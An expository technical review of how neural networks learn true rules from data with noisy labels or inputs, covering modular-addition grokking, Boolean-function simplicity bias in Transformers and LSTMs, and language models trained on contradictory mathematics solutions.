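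Gromov (2023) found weights that solve the task exactly in a network with one hidden layer, provided that each hidden unit squares its input. The score for answer q is

f_q(a, b) = Σₖ W_qk (U_ka + V_kb)²,

where the sum runs over the hidden units, U and V hold the weights from the two input numbers, and W holds the weights to the answers. Each unit k has a frequency σ, which sets ω = 2πσ/p, and two phases φ and ψ. Its weights, up to a constant, are

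U_ka = cos(ωa + φ), V_kb = cos(ωb + ψ), W_qk = cos(ωq + φ + ψ).

Squaring the sum of two cosines produces a product of cosines, which equals a cosine of the sum plus a cosine of the difference. The first is cos(ω(a + b) + φ + ψ). Multiplying it by the output weight gives ½ cos(ω(a + b − q)) plus a term that still contains the phases. The phases vanish from the useful term because the output phase equals the sum of the input phases. All the other terms keep their phases, which differ from unit to unit, so these terms cancel when the network has enough units.

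What remains is largest when q is the correct answer. A single frequency barely distinguishes neighbouring answers. With p = 97 and σ = 1, the cosine is 1 for the correct answer and 0.998 for the next one. But if all 48 distinct frequencies contribute equally, their cosines add up to 48 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every wrong one.

### A network trained on a third of wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained such a network with p = 97 and 500 hidden units on half the pairs. They redrew 35% of the training labels at random from all 97 answers, so just under 35% were wrong. They used AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, and computed the squared error on the full training set at every step. The network had about 31 weights per training pair, ample room to store the errors.

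Without regularisation, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training set, wrong labels included, and the unseen pairs. Copying labels from similar examples would allow only about 65% on the unseen pairs. Doshi and colleagues call this state coexistence. They found five other states by varying the amount of data, corruption and regularisation. "Inversion" means that test accuracy is higher than training accuracy.

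| State | Typical conditions | Training accuracy | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Very little data or very heavy corruption | Near 100% | Chance, about 1% |
| Coexistence | No regularisation | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Partial inversion | Moderate weight decay or dropout, or plenty of data | Between 1 − ρ and 100% | Near 100% |
| Full inversion | Stronger weight decay or dropout | About 1 − ρ | Near 100% |
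| Forgetting | Extreme weight decay | High at first, then chance | High at first, then chance |
| Confusion | Extreme dropout | Low | Low |

In full inversion, the network gives the correct answer even for the training pairs whose labels are wrong. Those answers count as errors, so its training accuracy settles at about 100(1 − ρ)%, or 65% here.

With enough weight decay, the network first reaches high accuracy on both the training and test sets, as in coexistence. It later unlearns the wrong labels, so its training accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 65%. This resembles the cleanup phase of ordinary grokking. On clean data, removing the memorised answers doesn't lower training accuracy because the rule gives the same answers, so the removal shows up in training accuracy only when some labels are corrupted.

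### Telling the two kinds of units apart

A unit that takes part in the cosine solution has weights with a single frequency. A unit that stores arbitrary exceptions has no reason to. Doshi and colleagues measured the difference with the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which comes from physics. For a list of weights whose Fourier transform has the entries c₁ to c_p,

IPR = Σ |cⱼ|⁴ / (Σ |cⱼ|²)².

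If only one entry differs from zero, the ratio is 1. If all 97 entries have size 1, the numerator is 97 and the denominator is 97², so the ratio is 1/97, or about 0.01. A complex Fourier transform splits a real cosine into two equal entries, so its ratio is 1/2, about fifty times the value for a flat spectrum. The team averaged the ratio over each unit's three lists of weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the answers.

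In coexistence, the units fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. To test what each group did, the team removed units one at a time. When they removed the units with the lowest ratios first, the network reproduced steadily fewer of the wrong training labels, while its accuracy on the test set and on the correctly labelled pairs stayed high. When they removed the units with the highest ratios first, test accuracy fell, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. Removing the highest-ratio units first from a network in partial inversion made it reproduce more of the wrong labels than before, because the periodic units had been overriding the memorised labels.

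The outputs show the same competition. For a mislabelled training pair, the network's scores peak at both the wrong label and the correct answer. The wrong label's peak is higher in coexistence, the two are about equal in partial inversion, and the correct answer's peak is much higher in full inversion. So the rule contributes to the output even where the memorised label scores higher.

With little or no weight decay, units with low ratios also help cancel the unwanted terms in the cosine solution, so removing them can raise the test loss even though accuracy stays high.

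### How regularisation tips the balance

Under weight decay, a weight survives only if the gradient keeps restoring it. Thousands of training pairs help restore the periodic weights, but only one pair helps restore a weight that stores a single error. In full inversion, hardly any units with low ratios remained. The weight decay was extreme, though. At a setting of 15 and the team's learning rate of 0.01, the usual version of AdamW shrinks every weight by 15% per step. At 20, the network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights collapsed towards zero.

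Dropout has a similar effect for a different reason. With 500 units and 48 frequencies, about ten units can share each frequency, so the network still computes the sum when dropout turns some of them off. It has no spare units like these for a memorised exception.

BatchNorm rescales each unit's output to a standard size within a batch and then multiplies it by a learned factor. In a run with 65% of the pairs used for training, 20% corruption and batches of 64, about as many memorising units remained as without BatchNorm, but their learned factors were small, so they had little influence on the output. Without any other regularisation, smaller batches also favoured the rule.

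These effects depend on the architecture. One-layer Transformers and three-layer networks of hinge units reached full inversion only with weight decay. With the usual classification loss, the two-layer network needed much more regularisation and inverted only within a narrow range of weight decay. On MNIST, weight decay also made a four-layer network ignore wrong labels, whereas dropout lowered both training and test accuracy.

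### Larger networks and heavier noise

Liu and Lu repeated the task in May 2026 with p = 113, hinge units and the classification loss. They trained on half of the 12,769 pairs and used widths from 17 to 4,097 hidden units. Every corrupted label differed from the correct one. Each network trained for 200,000 passes through the training set with Adam, AdamW or Muon. Plain SGD did poorly, as only one of the combinations of learning rate and weight decay they tried generalised noticeably, and its test accuracy was still low and rising at the end.

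Test error consistently showed double descent, a pattern that Belkin and colleagues described in 2019. As networks grow, test error first falls, then rises near the critical size, at which they can only just fit every training label, and then falls again. The usual explanation is that a network of the critical size has to distort its whole function to fit the incorrect labels, while a much larger one can memorise them with less damage to its other predictions. In this task, bigger networks generalised at least as well as smaller ones past the critical size. Stronger weight decay raised the critical size because it reduces a network's effective capacity.

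Test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain width for units that square their input, but not for hinge units. Liu and Lu suggest that this is because squaring is symmetric, which limits how a unit can store errors without disturbing the rule. Another experiment supports the idea that a network needs room to store its errors. When both input numbers shared the same weights, the network had to give the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, so it couldn't fit different wrong labels for the two, and the rule and the memorised errors never coexisted. They did coexist when the experimenters gave both orders the same wrong label.

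At ρ = 80%, memorised errors heavily corrupted the output of the hinge networks. Liu and Lu then filtered the weights. For each hidden unit, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights and removed every other frequency from all three lists of weights. The filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy. A network made of the discarded frequencies could still reproduce wrong labels but barely generalised.

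Filtering could not have created the rule by itself, because it does not change the trained phases. The cosine solution requires the output phase to equal the sum of the input phases. This held approximately in the trained networks, though less precisely as the noise increased. In an untrained network, the phases would be unrelated, and the useful terms would cancel out along with the rest.

After training, replacing the hinge with a square, or with its mirror image, maintained or improved test accuracy and reduced agreement with the wrong labels. The stored errors, not the rule, therefore depend on the hinge's exact shape. In a Transformer, a cruder filter that kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%.

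Removing whole units helped much less than filtering. Liu and Lu ranked units by their IPR, or by the largest contribution each could make to the output, and kept the top-ranked ones. This improved test accuracy mainly when the noise was light. They conclude that the rule is spread over many units that also store errors. Doshi and colleagues found a cleaner separation, but they used fewer wrong labels, a different loss and units that square their input.

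### When the errors come first

Liu and Lu observed a reversed learning order, with wrong labels learned slightly before correct ones. This happened with every optimiser they used and was more marked at lower noise rates.

They explain it through the gradient. Let g_c and g_n be the summed gradients of the correctly and wrongly labelled examples, and N_c and N_n the numbers of examples. After a small step along the full gradient, the loss per example falls at rates proportional to

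s_c = g_c · (g_c + g_n) / N_c and s_n = g_n · (g_c + g_n) / N_n.

Early in training, the gradients from the correct and wrong labels partly oppose each other, but the network makes progress on both. Liu and Lu argue that progress can be faster on the wrong labels because it is divided among fewer examples. With full batches, the same wrong labels also contribute to every update, whereas each small batch contains different ones.

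A small group isn't enough on its own, because if all examples had gradients of equal length in unrelated directions, both rates would be the same whatever the group sizes. The gradients of the wrong labels must also be larger in proportion, or those of the correct labels must cancel each other more.

The structure of the addition table may explain this. For a given first number, each answer occurs exactly once, so two correctly labelled pairs with the same first number never share a label, but a wrong label can match a correct one. At ρ = 30%, a wrongly labelled pair shares its first number and label with 0.5 other training pairs on average, compared with 0.15 for a correctly labelled pair. The same holds for the second number. A network that has only begun to associate labels with single numbers would therefore fit the wrong labels better. If this conjecture is right, the gap should be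 larger at lower noise rates, as Liu and Lu observed.

They also report the reversed order on MNIST, but those numbers don't support it. At ρ = 5%, after one pass through the data, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the correct ones. A network that is right 2.86% of the time gives one of nine wrong answers the rest of the time, so it should match a random wrong label in 97.14/9 = 10.8% of cases without having memorised any. After the second pass, accuracy on the correct labels was 46.29%, which predicts a 6.0% match on the wrong ones, and the measured value was 6.47%. The results at ρ = 20% also fit this calculation. The network started below chance on the correct labels, and these figures give no evidence that it was memorising the wrong ones.

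The reversal in arithmetic is more convincing, since with 113 answers such coincidences account for less than 1% accuracy. Full batches can't be the whole explanation, because the theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak also uses the full gradient and gives the usual order. It assumes that inputs of the same class lie close together. Two pictures of a frog share features that a network can use from the first step, and their gradients add up, whereas the pairs 60 + 50 and 3 + 10 share no such features until the network has learned to add.

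### Decoding true labels from image networks

Image classification has no known exact solution to compare the weights with, so Ketha and Ramaswamy decoded the classes from the hidden layers. For each class, they collected a layer's outputs for all training images with that label, whether or not the label was correct, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those outputs mostly lie. They then assigned each test image to the class whose directions were closest in angle to the image's output. Neither the network nor this classifier, called a probe, had access to the true training labels.

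The table shows the clean test accuracy, in percent, of the networks and of the probe on the best layer. Choosing the layer by test accuracy slightly inflates the probe's score.

| Network and data | Network, ρ = 36% | Probe, ρ = 36% | Network, ρ = 72% | Probe, ρ = 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 73.3 | 96.5 | 32.1 | 83.4 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 61.4 | 81.9 | 25.6 | 73.9 |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 40.4 | 50.2 | 19.7 | 32.4 |
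| 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 43.9 |

The most striking result, 83.4% accuracy on MNIST with 72% of the labels wrong, is weak evidence that the network learned the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the same probe to an untrained network with random weights, and it did at least as well. Digits are easy to tell apart, and the probe pools thousands of images per label, so it can overcome the errors even without training. In most other cases, the probe did better on at least one layer of the trained network than on the untrained one, which is better evidence that the network had learned something about the true classes.

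In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tracked the probe's accuracy through training. In most networks, it rose together with the network's own accuracy, peaked early, and then fell less than the network's did. A different decoder, a linear classifier that minimised the loss on the corrupted labels, often lost accuracy along with the network, probably because it was fitting the same errors.

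The same paper tested whether the network itself could use this information. A simpler probe describes each class by a single direction, and these directions can replace the weights of the network's output layer. Late in training, this replacement raised clean test accuracy in most of the networks without any further training. The ResNet was an exception, because its useful information lay in early layers that the replacement doesn't reach. When training on the corrupted labels continued, accuracy often fell again.

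### Whether a hidden rule counts as survival

In coexistence, the rule survives in the strongest sense, since the network applies it to new pairs while reproducing every wrong label. In the hinge networks at 80% noise, the rule survives only in the weaker sense that it is somewhere in the weights. This still matters for explaining how training works, because gradient descent produced matching phases while reducing the loss on thousands of arbitrary labels, even though those phases did not help fit the labels.

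The evidence is weaker when the extraction method can supply part of the answer itself. Frequency filtering uses no labels, but it requires knowing beforehand that the solution consists of cosines, and anyone who knows that could get the answers without the network by adding the numbers. The image probes don't require such knowledge, but they need an untrained network for comparison, as the MNIST case shows.

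A rule that doesn't control the network's output is of little value to users until they can make the output follow it. Ketha and Ramaswamy tried to do this by relabelling the training images with the probe's predictions and training the networks further. Accuracy improved for the convolutional networks and for the MLP on MNIST, sometimes by a lot. It barely changed for the MLP on CIFAR-10, where the new labels contained slightly more errors than the old ones.

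## Noise in the inputs, where the best predictor is simpler than the truth

Under random label noise, the rule remains the best predictor as long as the correct label is the most common one. When the noise is in the inputs, another function, often simpler than the rule, can predict the training labels better.

### How flipped bits change the best answer

Suppose that every clean string of n bits is equally likely, and that noise flips each bit with probability p after the rule has assigned the label. Nobody who sees only the noisy string can know which clean string it came from, but the candidates aren't equally probable. A clean string that differs from the noisy one in d positions has probability

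p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d).

The best predictor takes a weighted majority vote over the possible clean inputs. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates that the rule labels 1, does the same for those it labels 0, and outputs the label with the larger total. Candidates closer to the noisy input are more probable, so they count for more.

The AND of three bits is 1 only for 111. If each bit is flipped with probability 25%, a noisy 111 was originally 111 with probability 0.75³, or 0.42. In the other 58% of cases, the original contained a 0, so the correct label is 0. An original of 111 is even less likely for every other noisy string, so the best predictor always answers 0. On noisy inputs, it is wrong 12.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% for AND. On clean inputs, AND makes no errors, while always answering 0 is still wrong 12.5% of the time.

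The switch comes where (1 − p)³ = ½, which is a flip rate of about 0.206. Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018), in *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions*, proved a general version. Every function of n bits is its own best predictor as long as the flip rate is below

1 − 2^(−1/n),

and no higher limit holds for all functions, because OR, the mirror image of AND, switches at exactly this rate. The limit is 6.7% for ten bits and 0.7% for a hundred. They also showed that the best predictor makes at least half as many errors on noisy inputs as the rule does, so there is a ceiling on what a learner can gain by abandoning the rule.

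The best predictor tends to be simpler because noise in the inputs shrinks the high-frequency waves that make up a function of bits more than the low-frequency ones. If the two labels are −1 and +1, flipping labels at rate ρ multiplies the average label for every string by 1 − 2ρ, so its sign stays the same. Flipping each input bit at rate p instead multiplies a wave over m bits by (1 − 2p)^m, so waves over more bits shrink more. For example, AND on three bits is a constant of −¾ plus seven waves of size ¼, which are all positive on the string 111 and bring the total there to +1. At p = 0.25, the three waves over single bits shrink to a half of their size, the three over pairs to a quarter and the one over all three bits to an eighth. The total on 111 falls to −0.16, so the best prediction for that string changes from +1 to −1.

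For random functions, Peters and colleagues calculated how much simplicity this adds. A function chosen at random from all functions of n bits has an average sensitivity of n/2. When n is large, the average sensitivity of its best predictor is about

(n/π) × arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) ),

which is 0.34n at a flip rate of 20% and 0.24n at 30%. This is a fact about the data, and it holds before anyone trains a network. It is only true on average, since they found a weighted vote over six bits whose best predictor is more sensitive than the rule. But the best predictor was never the more sensitive one for any function of up to four bits, or for any of several million random functions of five to eight bits.

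### Why majority and parity are special

Weinberger and Shayevitz call a function self-predicting if it is its own best predictor when the inputs are noisy. Parity is self-predicting at any flip rate p below 50%, because it is a single wave, which noise can shrink but not reverse. The noisy string has the right parity whenever an even number of the relevant bits flip. With k relevant bits, the probability of this is ½(1 + (1 − 2p)^k), which is always above a half. For four bits it is 70% at a flip rate of 10% and 56% at 20%.

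Majority over an odd number of bits is also self-predicting at every noise rate. It treats all bits alike, changing a 0 to a 1 never changes its answer from 1 to 0, and flipping every bit reverses its answer. The best predictor also has these three properties, and majority is the only function that has all three.

With an even number of bits, majority is not symmetric between 0 and 1, because ties have to go one way. Peters and colleagues count a tie as 1, so majority over four bits returns 1 for 11 of the 16 strings. At a flip rate of 32%, the best predictor is OR, which returns 1 unless all four bits are 0. OR is wrong on 29.8% of noisy inputs, compared with 32.0% for majority, but it is also wrong on a quarter of clean inputs.

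Most functions don't have this protection. Weinberger and Shayevitz proved that, at any fixed flip rate up to about 9.7%, the share of self-predicting functions falls faster than exponentially as the number of bits grows. Majority and parity are standard test functions in this field, so experiments using only these two can make a network look much more robust to input noise than it would be on other functions.

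### Transformers and LSTMs when the rule is still the best predictor

Researchers have mostly compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal memory. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) found that Transformers have a stronger bias than LSTMs towards functions with low sensitivity. When both fitted 1,000 randomly labelled strings perfectly, the Transformers learned much less sensitive functions.

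They then flipped labels but not inputs. In ten data sets, the rule was a random function of 5 bits out of 50, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. The Transformers recovered the rule perfectly in all ten. The LSTMs fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and stayed below 75% accuracy on clean test data. With parity over 4 of 40 bits and up to 20% wrong labels, the Transformers again reached perfect accuracy on clean test data. Their training accuracy settled at 1 − ρ, the fraction of labels that were correct, although in some cases they began to fit the errors after much longer training. The LSTMs stayed near chance on parity even without noise.

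Bhattamishra and colleagues say that low sensitivity does not directly explain the success on parity, and the Transformers lost their advantage when the strings varied in length. The LSTMs did well on parity over all 40 bits, which has the highest possible sensitivity, but the Transformers failed. Bhattamishra and colleagues also found no clear difference in sensitivity between the two on two collections of film reviews, whereas Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* that low sensitivity distinguishes Transformers across several kinds of data. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) object to the measure itself in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, arguing that average sensitivity doesn't explain why large language models seem to depend on only a few parts of their input.

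Peters and colleagues trained the same two kinds of network, Transformers and LSTMs, on inputs with some bits flipped. For each task and flip rate, they trained each kind 300 times, with random starting weights and settings drawn from ranges that had worked on clean data. The majority tasks had 2,000 training examples and 20 to 50 input bits, of which 3 or 5 were relevant. Without noise, both kinds learned these tasks reliably. At modest flip rates, the median Transformer beat the best of the 300 LSTMs and came close to the highest accuracy possible with that noise.

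Parity over 4 of 20 bits was harder, and many Transformer and LSTM runs failed. On clean data the two architectures succeeded about equally often, but with noise almost only Transformers learned the rule. Size can't explain the result, since the median Transformer in this task had about 32,500 weights and the median LSTM had 46,500.

### Noisy parity as label noise

For parity, input noise is equivalent to label noise. Flipping bits in a string reverses its parity only when an odd number of the relevant bits flip. The noisy strings are as uniformly random as the clean ones, so the learner sees the same distribution of data as it would if labels had been flipped at random. For four relevant bits, flipping each bit with probability 10% has the same effect as a label noise rate of 29.5%.

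The same is true of the "noisy features" that Paren used to compare MLPs with Transformers. The label of each d-bit string is the parity of a hidden half of its bits. Paren flips one relevant bit in 0 to 40% of the examples, which makes the label wrong for those strings. This share is therefore the noise rate ρ, and the parity rule is the best predictor throughout. The experiments test whether a network learns a complicated rule rather than memorising errors, but they can't show what happens when noise makes another function the best predictor.

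Larger training sets increased the Transformers' advantage on noisy labels but did little to help them with long strings. With clean labels, an MLP reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The Transformer also learned 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples, but its test accuracy on them fell to 73.6% with 80,000.

More data hurt because Paren fixed the number of training steps at 10,000. The table gives the Transformer's percentage accuracy on clean 18-bit strings, first with this fixed budget and then with a budget that grows with the training set so that the network trains on each example about 320 times.

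| Training examples | Training accuracy, fixed budget | Test accuracy, fixed budget | Training accuracy, growing budget | Test accuracy, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With 2,400 examples and the fixed budget, the network memorised its training set and learned nothing about parity. With 80,000, it couldn't fit the training set in time. The growing budget fixed this, so the extra data had slowed the network down without limiting what it could eventually learn. The two budgets are identical at 8,000 examples, so the five-point gap between the two test results in that row shows roughly how much the averages vary by chance.

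Paren argues that more varied data slows training even when the number of training steps also grows. At 22 bits, the network reached 90.4% training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77.1% with 240,000 and ten times as many steps. This is weaker evidence, because a small training set is also easier to memorise, and test accuracy was higher with the larger set (70.2% against 59.7%). With 80,000 examples and a fixed number of steps, the best schedule Paren tried was to train on a tenth of the data for 90% of the steps and then switch to the full set. In 2024, Charton and Kempe reported a similar benefit from repeating examples. The cause is unknown, though Paren suspects that varied data weakens the gradient signal that lets attention find the relevant bits.

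The Transformers also did poorly when simpler cues were present. Paren combined one parity that always matched the label with five short ones that each matched it only 60% of the time. When the models were trained on fresh examples at every step, which ruled out memorisation, the MLPs improved, but the Transformers often did worse than with 8,000 fixed examples.

Paren attributes the difference to the Transformers' stronger simplicity bias, but the Transformers also differed from the MLPs in size, dropout and weight decay. Weight decay probably mattered little, since at Paren's settings it would shrink the weights by only about 0.1% over 10,000 steps. Dropout is a more serious problem for the comparison because it can reduce memorisation in any architecture.

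### Random functions, where the rule stops being best

Peters and colleagues next gave Transformers 3,200 random functions, each depending on five to seven of ten input bits, at flip rates from 0 to 30%. Below about 10%, the function itself was usually still the best predictor, as the limit from Weinberger and Shayevitz implies. At higher rates, the best predictor usually differed from the function and was never more sensitive than it.

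The networks' accuracy on new noisy strings was close to the highest possible, and they hardly overfitted. Ten bits allow only 1,024 strings, so each appeared about five times among the 5,000 training examples, often with conflicting labels that no network could memorise. But on clean strings the networks did worse as the gap in sensitivity between the rule and the best predictor grew. They recovered the rule only where the two functions were nearly the same in both sensitivity and accuracy on noisy data.

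Bhattamishra and colleagues had also used random functions of a few bits, and their Transformers ignored the wrong labels and found the rule. The two experiments differ in other ways, including string length, but which function predicts best explains the opposite results. Under label noise, the rule was itself the simplest good solution.

These results alone don't show that simplicity bias did the harm. If the best predictor is clearly more accurate on noisy data than the true function, any learner that minimises its training loss should learn it, whether or not the learner has a bias toward simple functions.

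### The trap

To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues looked for a rule that is almost as accurate on noisy data as its best predictor but considerably more sensitive. At a flip rate of 20%, they found one that depends on eight of 14 bits and returns 1 when exactly three or four of those eight are 1.

The best predictor differs from this rule only for strings with two ones. Such a string probably lost or gained a few ones on the way, and its original had three or four of them with probability 51.8%. The best predictor therefore returns 1 for two, three or four ones. The calculation for the full set of strings gives the following:

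| Function | Accuracy on noisy strings (%) | Accuracy on clean strings (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule (three or four ones) | 62.0 | 100 | 3.5 |
| Best predictor (two, three or four ones) | 62.4 | 89.1 | 2.6 |

The best predictor and the rule disagree on about 1,100 of 10,000 training examples, and the best predictor is expected to get only 39 more of these right than the rule does. That difference typically varies by about 33 by chance, so the training data barely distinguish the two. A learner without a preference for simplicity could plausibly learn either one.

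The Transformers missed the rule because they moved towards the best predictor, and the LSTMs missed it because they memorised the training set. Peters and colleagues then subtracted λ times the network's estimated sensitivity from the loss, which penalised low-sensitivity functions. (Their abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, the reverse of the paper's method.) With λ at about 1, the Transformers no longer moved towards the best predictor, and most runs ended much closer to the rule.

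This works because the two functions have nearly the same loss on the labels, so a small reward for sensitivity makes the rule the better solution. The result is good evidence that the preference for low sensitivity had kept the networks on the wrong function, since the experimenters changed only that preference. The penalty is less promising as a remedy, because only a narrow range of λ worked, and noisy validation data can't be used to find the right value because they favour the wrong function. The penalty also failed for majority over four bits at a flip rate of 32%, where OR beats the rule by two percentage points rather than 0.4.

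All of these experiments flip bits independently in uniformly random strings, at rates that may be higher than in natural data. If flips tend to occur together, the best predictor can be more sensitive than the rule. Peters and colleagues didn't test language models, but they suspect that these could have similar trouble learning arithmetic from text with many errors.

Noisy held-out data can reveal when a network starts to memorise wrong labels. But when noise in the inputs makes the best predictor simpler than the true rule, the simpler function scores better than the rule on those data, and more data only make that ranking more certain. The Transformers resisted memorisation and kept their simplicity bias, but instead of the rule they learned a simple function that predicts new noisy strings about as well as possible.

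## Errors that follow a rule, and true exceptions

Random wrong labels partly cancel each other out, while errors that follow one false rule add up. A network that ignores isolated errors may also ignore true exceptions, such as irregular verbs.

### What random and coherent errors cost in bits

The two-part code puts a number on the difference. Take 10,000 training examples in ten classes, 500 of them with random wrong labels. Someone who already knows the rule still needs a list of corrections. Stating which 500 examples are wrong takes

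log₂ (10,000 choose 500) ≈ 2,860 bits,

and naming one of nine wrong labels for each takes another 500 × log₂ 9 ≈ 1,585 bits. The total is about 4,450 bits, or nine bits per error.

Now suppose all 500 errors come from an annotator who labels every white truck a car. One short sentence describes them all and may take fewer than a hundred bits in a suitable code. With ten times as much data and ten times as many errors, the list of random errors grows to about 44,500 bits, while the sentence stays the same length.

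Errors can also be partly predictable. If each class has one fixed wrong label but the errors fall on random examples, specifying the wrong labels takes almost no bits, while specifying their positions still takes about 2,860. If a visible mark identifies the mislabelled examples but their labels are random, specifying the errors takes only the 1,585 bits for the labels plus a short description of the mark.

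An error that follows a rule also does more damage outside the training set. A network that memorises a random error may still classify similar images correctly, but one that has learned the annotator's rule will call every new white truck a car.

This count describes an ideal coder, though, and a rule with a short description, such as parity, can still be hard to learn by gradient descent. It therefore takes an experiment to find out whether networks resist random errors more than coherent ones.

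### A corpus that contradicts itself

Krestnikov (2026) ran that experiment with language models in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its latest version withdraws several claims made in the first.

Each of the main corpora contained 5,000 mathematics problems (arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation). Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, and neither was labeled. In the corpus with random errors, each wrong solution contained an arbitrary mistake, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the corpus with coherent errors, the wrong solutions to all problems of a type followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov trained Transformers of four sizes from scratch on each corpus.

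To measure what a model preferred, he listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, 12 on average for random errors. He then calculated the aggregate share of the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)).

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%, whether it has memorised the one wrong solution in the corpus or spreads its guesses over all twelve. Matching those frequencies minimises the training loss, so a score above 50% would mean that training favours correct solutions more than minimising the loss requires.

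The table gives percentages averaged over four runs.

| Weights | Share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, coherent errors | Share, coherent errors, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

When the errors were random, the largest model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, nine points more than its frequency in the training data. The smaller models showed no such preference. Their very low shares don't mean that they preferred errors, because small models also assign probability to solutions that never occurred in training. Even on a related corpus with no wrong answers, the smallest model gave the correct solution only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

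The models showed no preference for correct solutions over coherent errors at any size. The shares are slightly below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Comparing only solutions of equal length brings the shares closer to 50%.

A second corpus mixed correct and wrong solutions without pairing them. With random errors, the share of correct solutions was 59.4% at 86 million weights. The preference for correct solutions already appeared at 12 million weights, so the size at which it begins depends on the data. The preference persisted when the corpus had four random errors for each correct solution. The largest model reached a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from matching the frequencies in the data.

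### Why pair accuracy misleads

Studies of contradictory data usually measure pair accuracy, the percentage of problems on which a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution. Even the smallest model has a pair accuracy of 71.7%, which seems to show a bias toward correct solutions.

Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half equally among twelve wrong ones. Each wrong solution gets about 4%, so the correct one, at 50%, is more probable in every pair. Pair accuracy is 100%, although the total probability of a wrong answer is also 50%.

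Krestnikov measured how much this splitting matters by varying the number of false rules. Each wrong solution followed one of the rules, chosen at random. The smallest model's pair accuracy was 47% with one rule and 79% with two, but the aggregate share stayed at about 48%. With ten rules, pair accuracy reached 90% and the share fell to 39%. The first version of the preprint used the jump from 47% to 79% as its main evidence that models reject falsehoods that need long descriptions. The latest version attributes the jump to splitting.

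The same arithmetic explains much of the robustness to random wrong labels, since the correct label is still the most common one when errors are scattered. High accuracy on clean test data therefore shows that the network has combined information from its examples well, but not that training favours correct labels for any reason other than their frequency.

Splitting helps anyone who uses only the top answer. In Krestnikov's test, the largest models wrote out solutions by always choosing the most probable next character. Those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors.

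### Testing whether compression is the cause

To test description length directly, Krestnikov used a single false rule that could be made longer. It replaced the product of a and b with

a·b + T[|a| mod L],

where T is a fixed table of L numbers. A larger L means a longer rule, but each problem still has exactly one wrong answer. If models resist false rules more strongly the longer they are, the correct answer's share should rise with L. At 86 million weights, it was 55.6% for L = 1, then 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3% for L = 4, 16 and 64.

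The result was different in a comparison with only the wrong answer in the corpus, where the share rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. This is again an effect of splitting. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its guesses over all the numbers in it, so the one wrong answer in the comparison gets less probability.

The flat result is weaker evidence against the compression idea than it looks. With at most 18 possible answers per problem, a table of 64 entries takes about 270 bits (64 × log₂ 18). Random errors in 5,000 problems with 12 options each would take about 18,000 bits. Even the longest rule therefore took far fewer bits than random errors would, and a two-part code would predict only a small effect.

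The case L = 1 is an exception to the main finding. The errors follow a single coherent rule, yet the correct answer had more than half the probability at all four model sizes. Krestnikov notes that this rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but he has no tested explanation. So some coherent errors are less probable than the correct answer, and it isn't clear which property determines this.

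Krestnikov's last control changed how predictable the errors were. The corpus again contained one wrong answer per problem, but this time it was picked by a selector, a formula applied to the problem. An easy selector used a single visible digit to look up one of ten numbers. A hard one used the sum of all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned it. Krestnikov scored these models against the same list of about 17 wrong answers per problem, so splitting could not favour one selector over another. The models used the design of Qwen3, a family of open language models, and he tested them on new problems. The table shows the correct answer's share in percent, for solutions of equal length.

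| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 418 million weights | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| Hard selector | 56.1 | 54.8 | not run | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Easy selector | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| One coherent rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| No wrong answers | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

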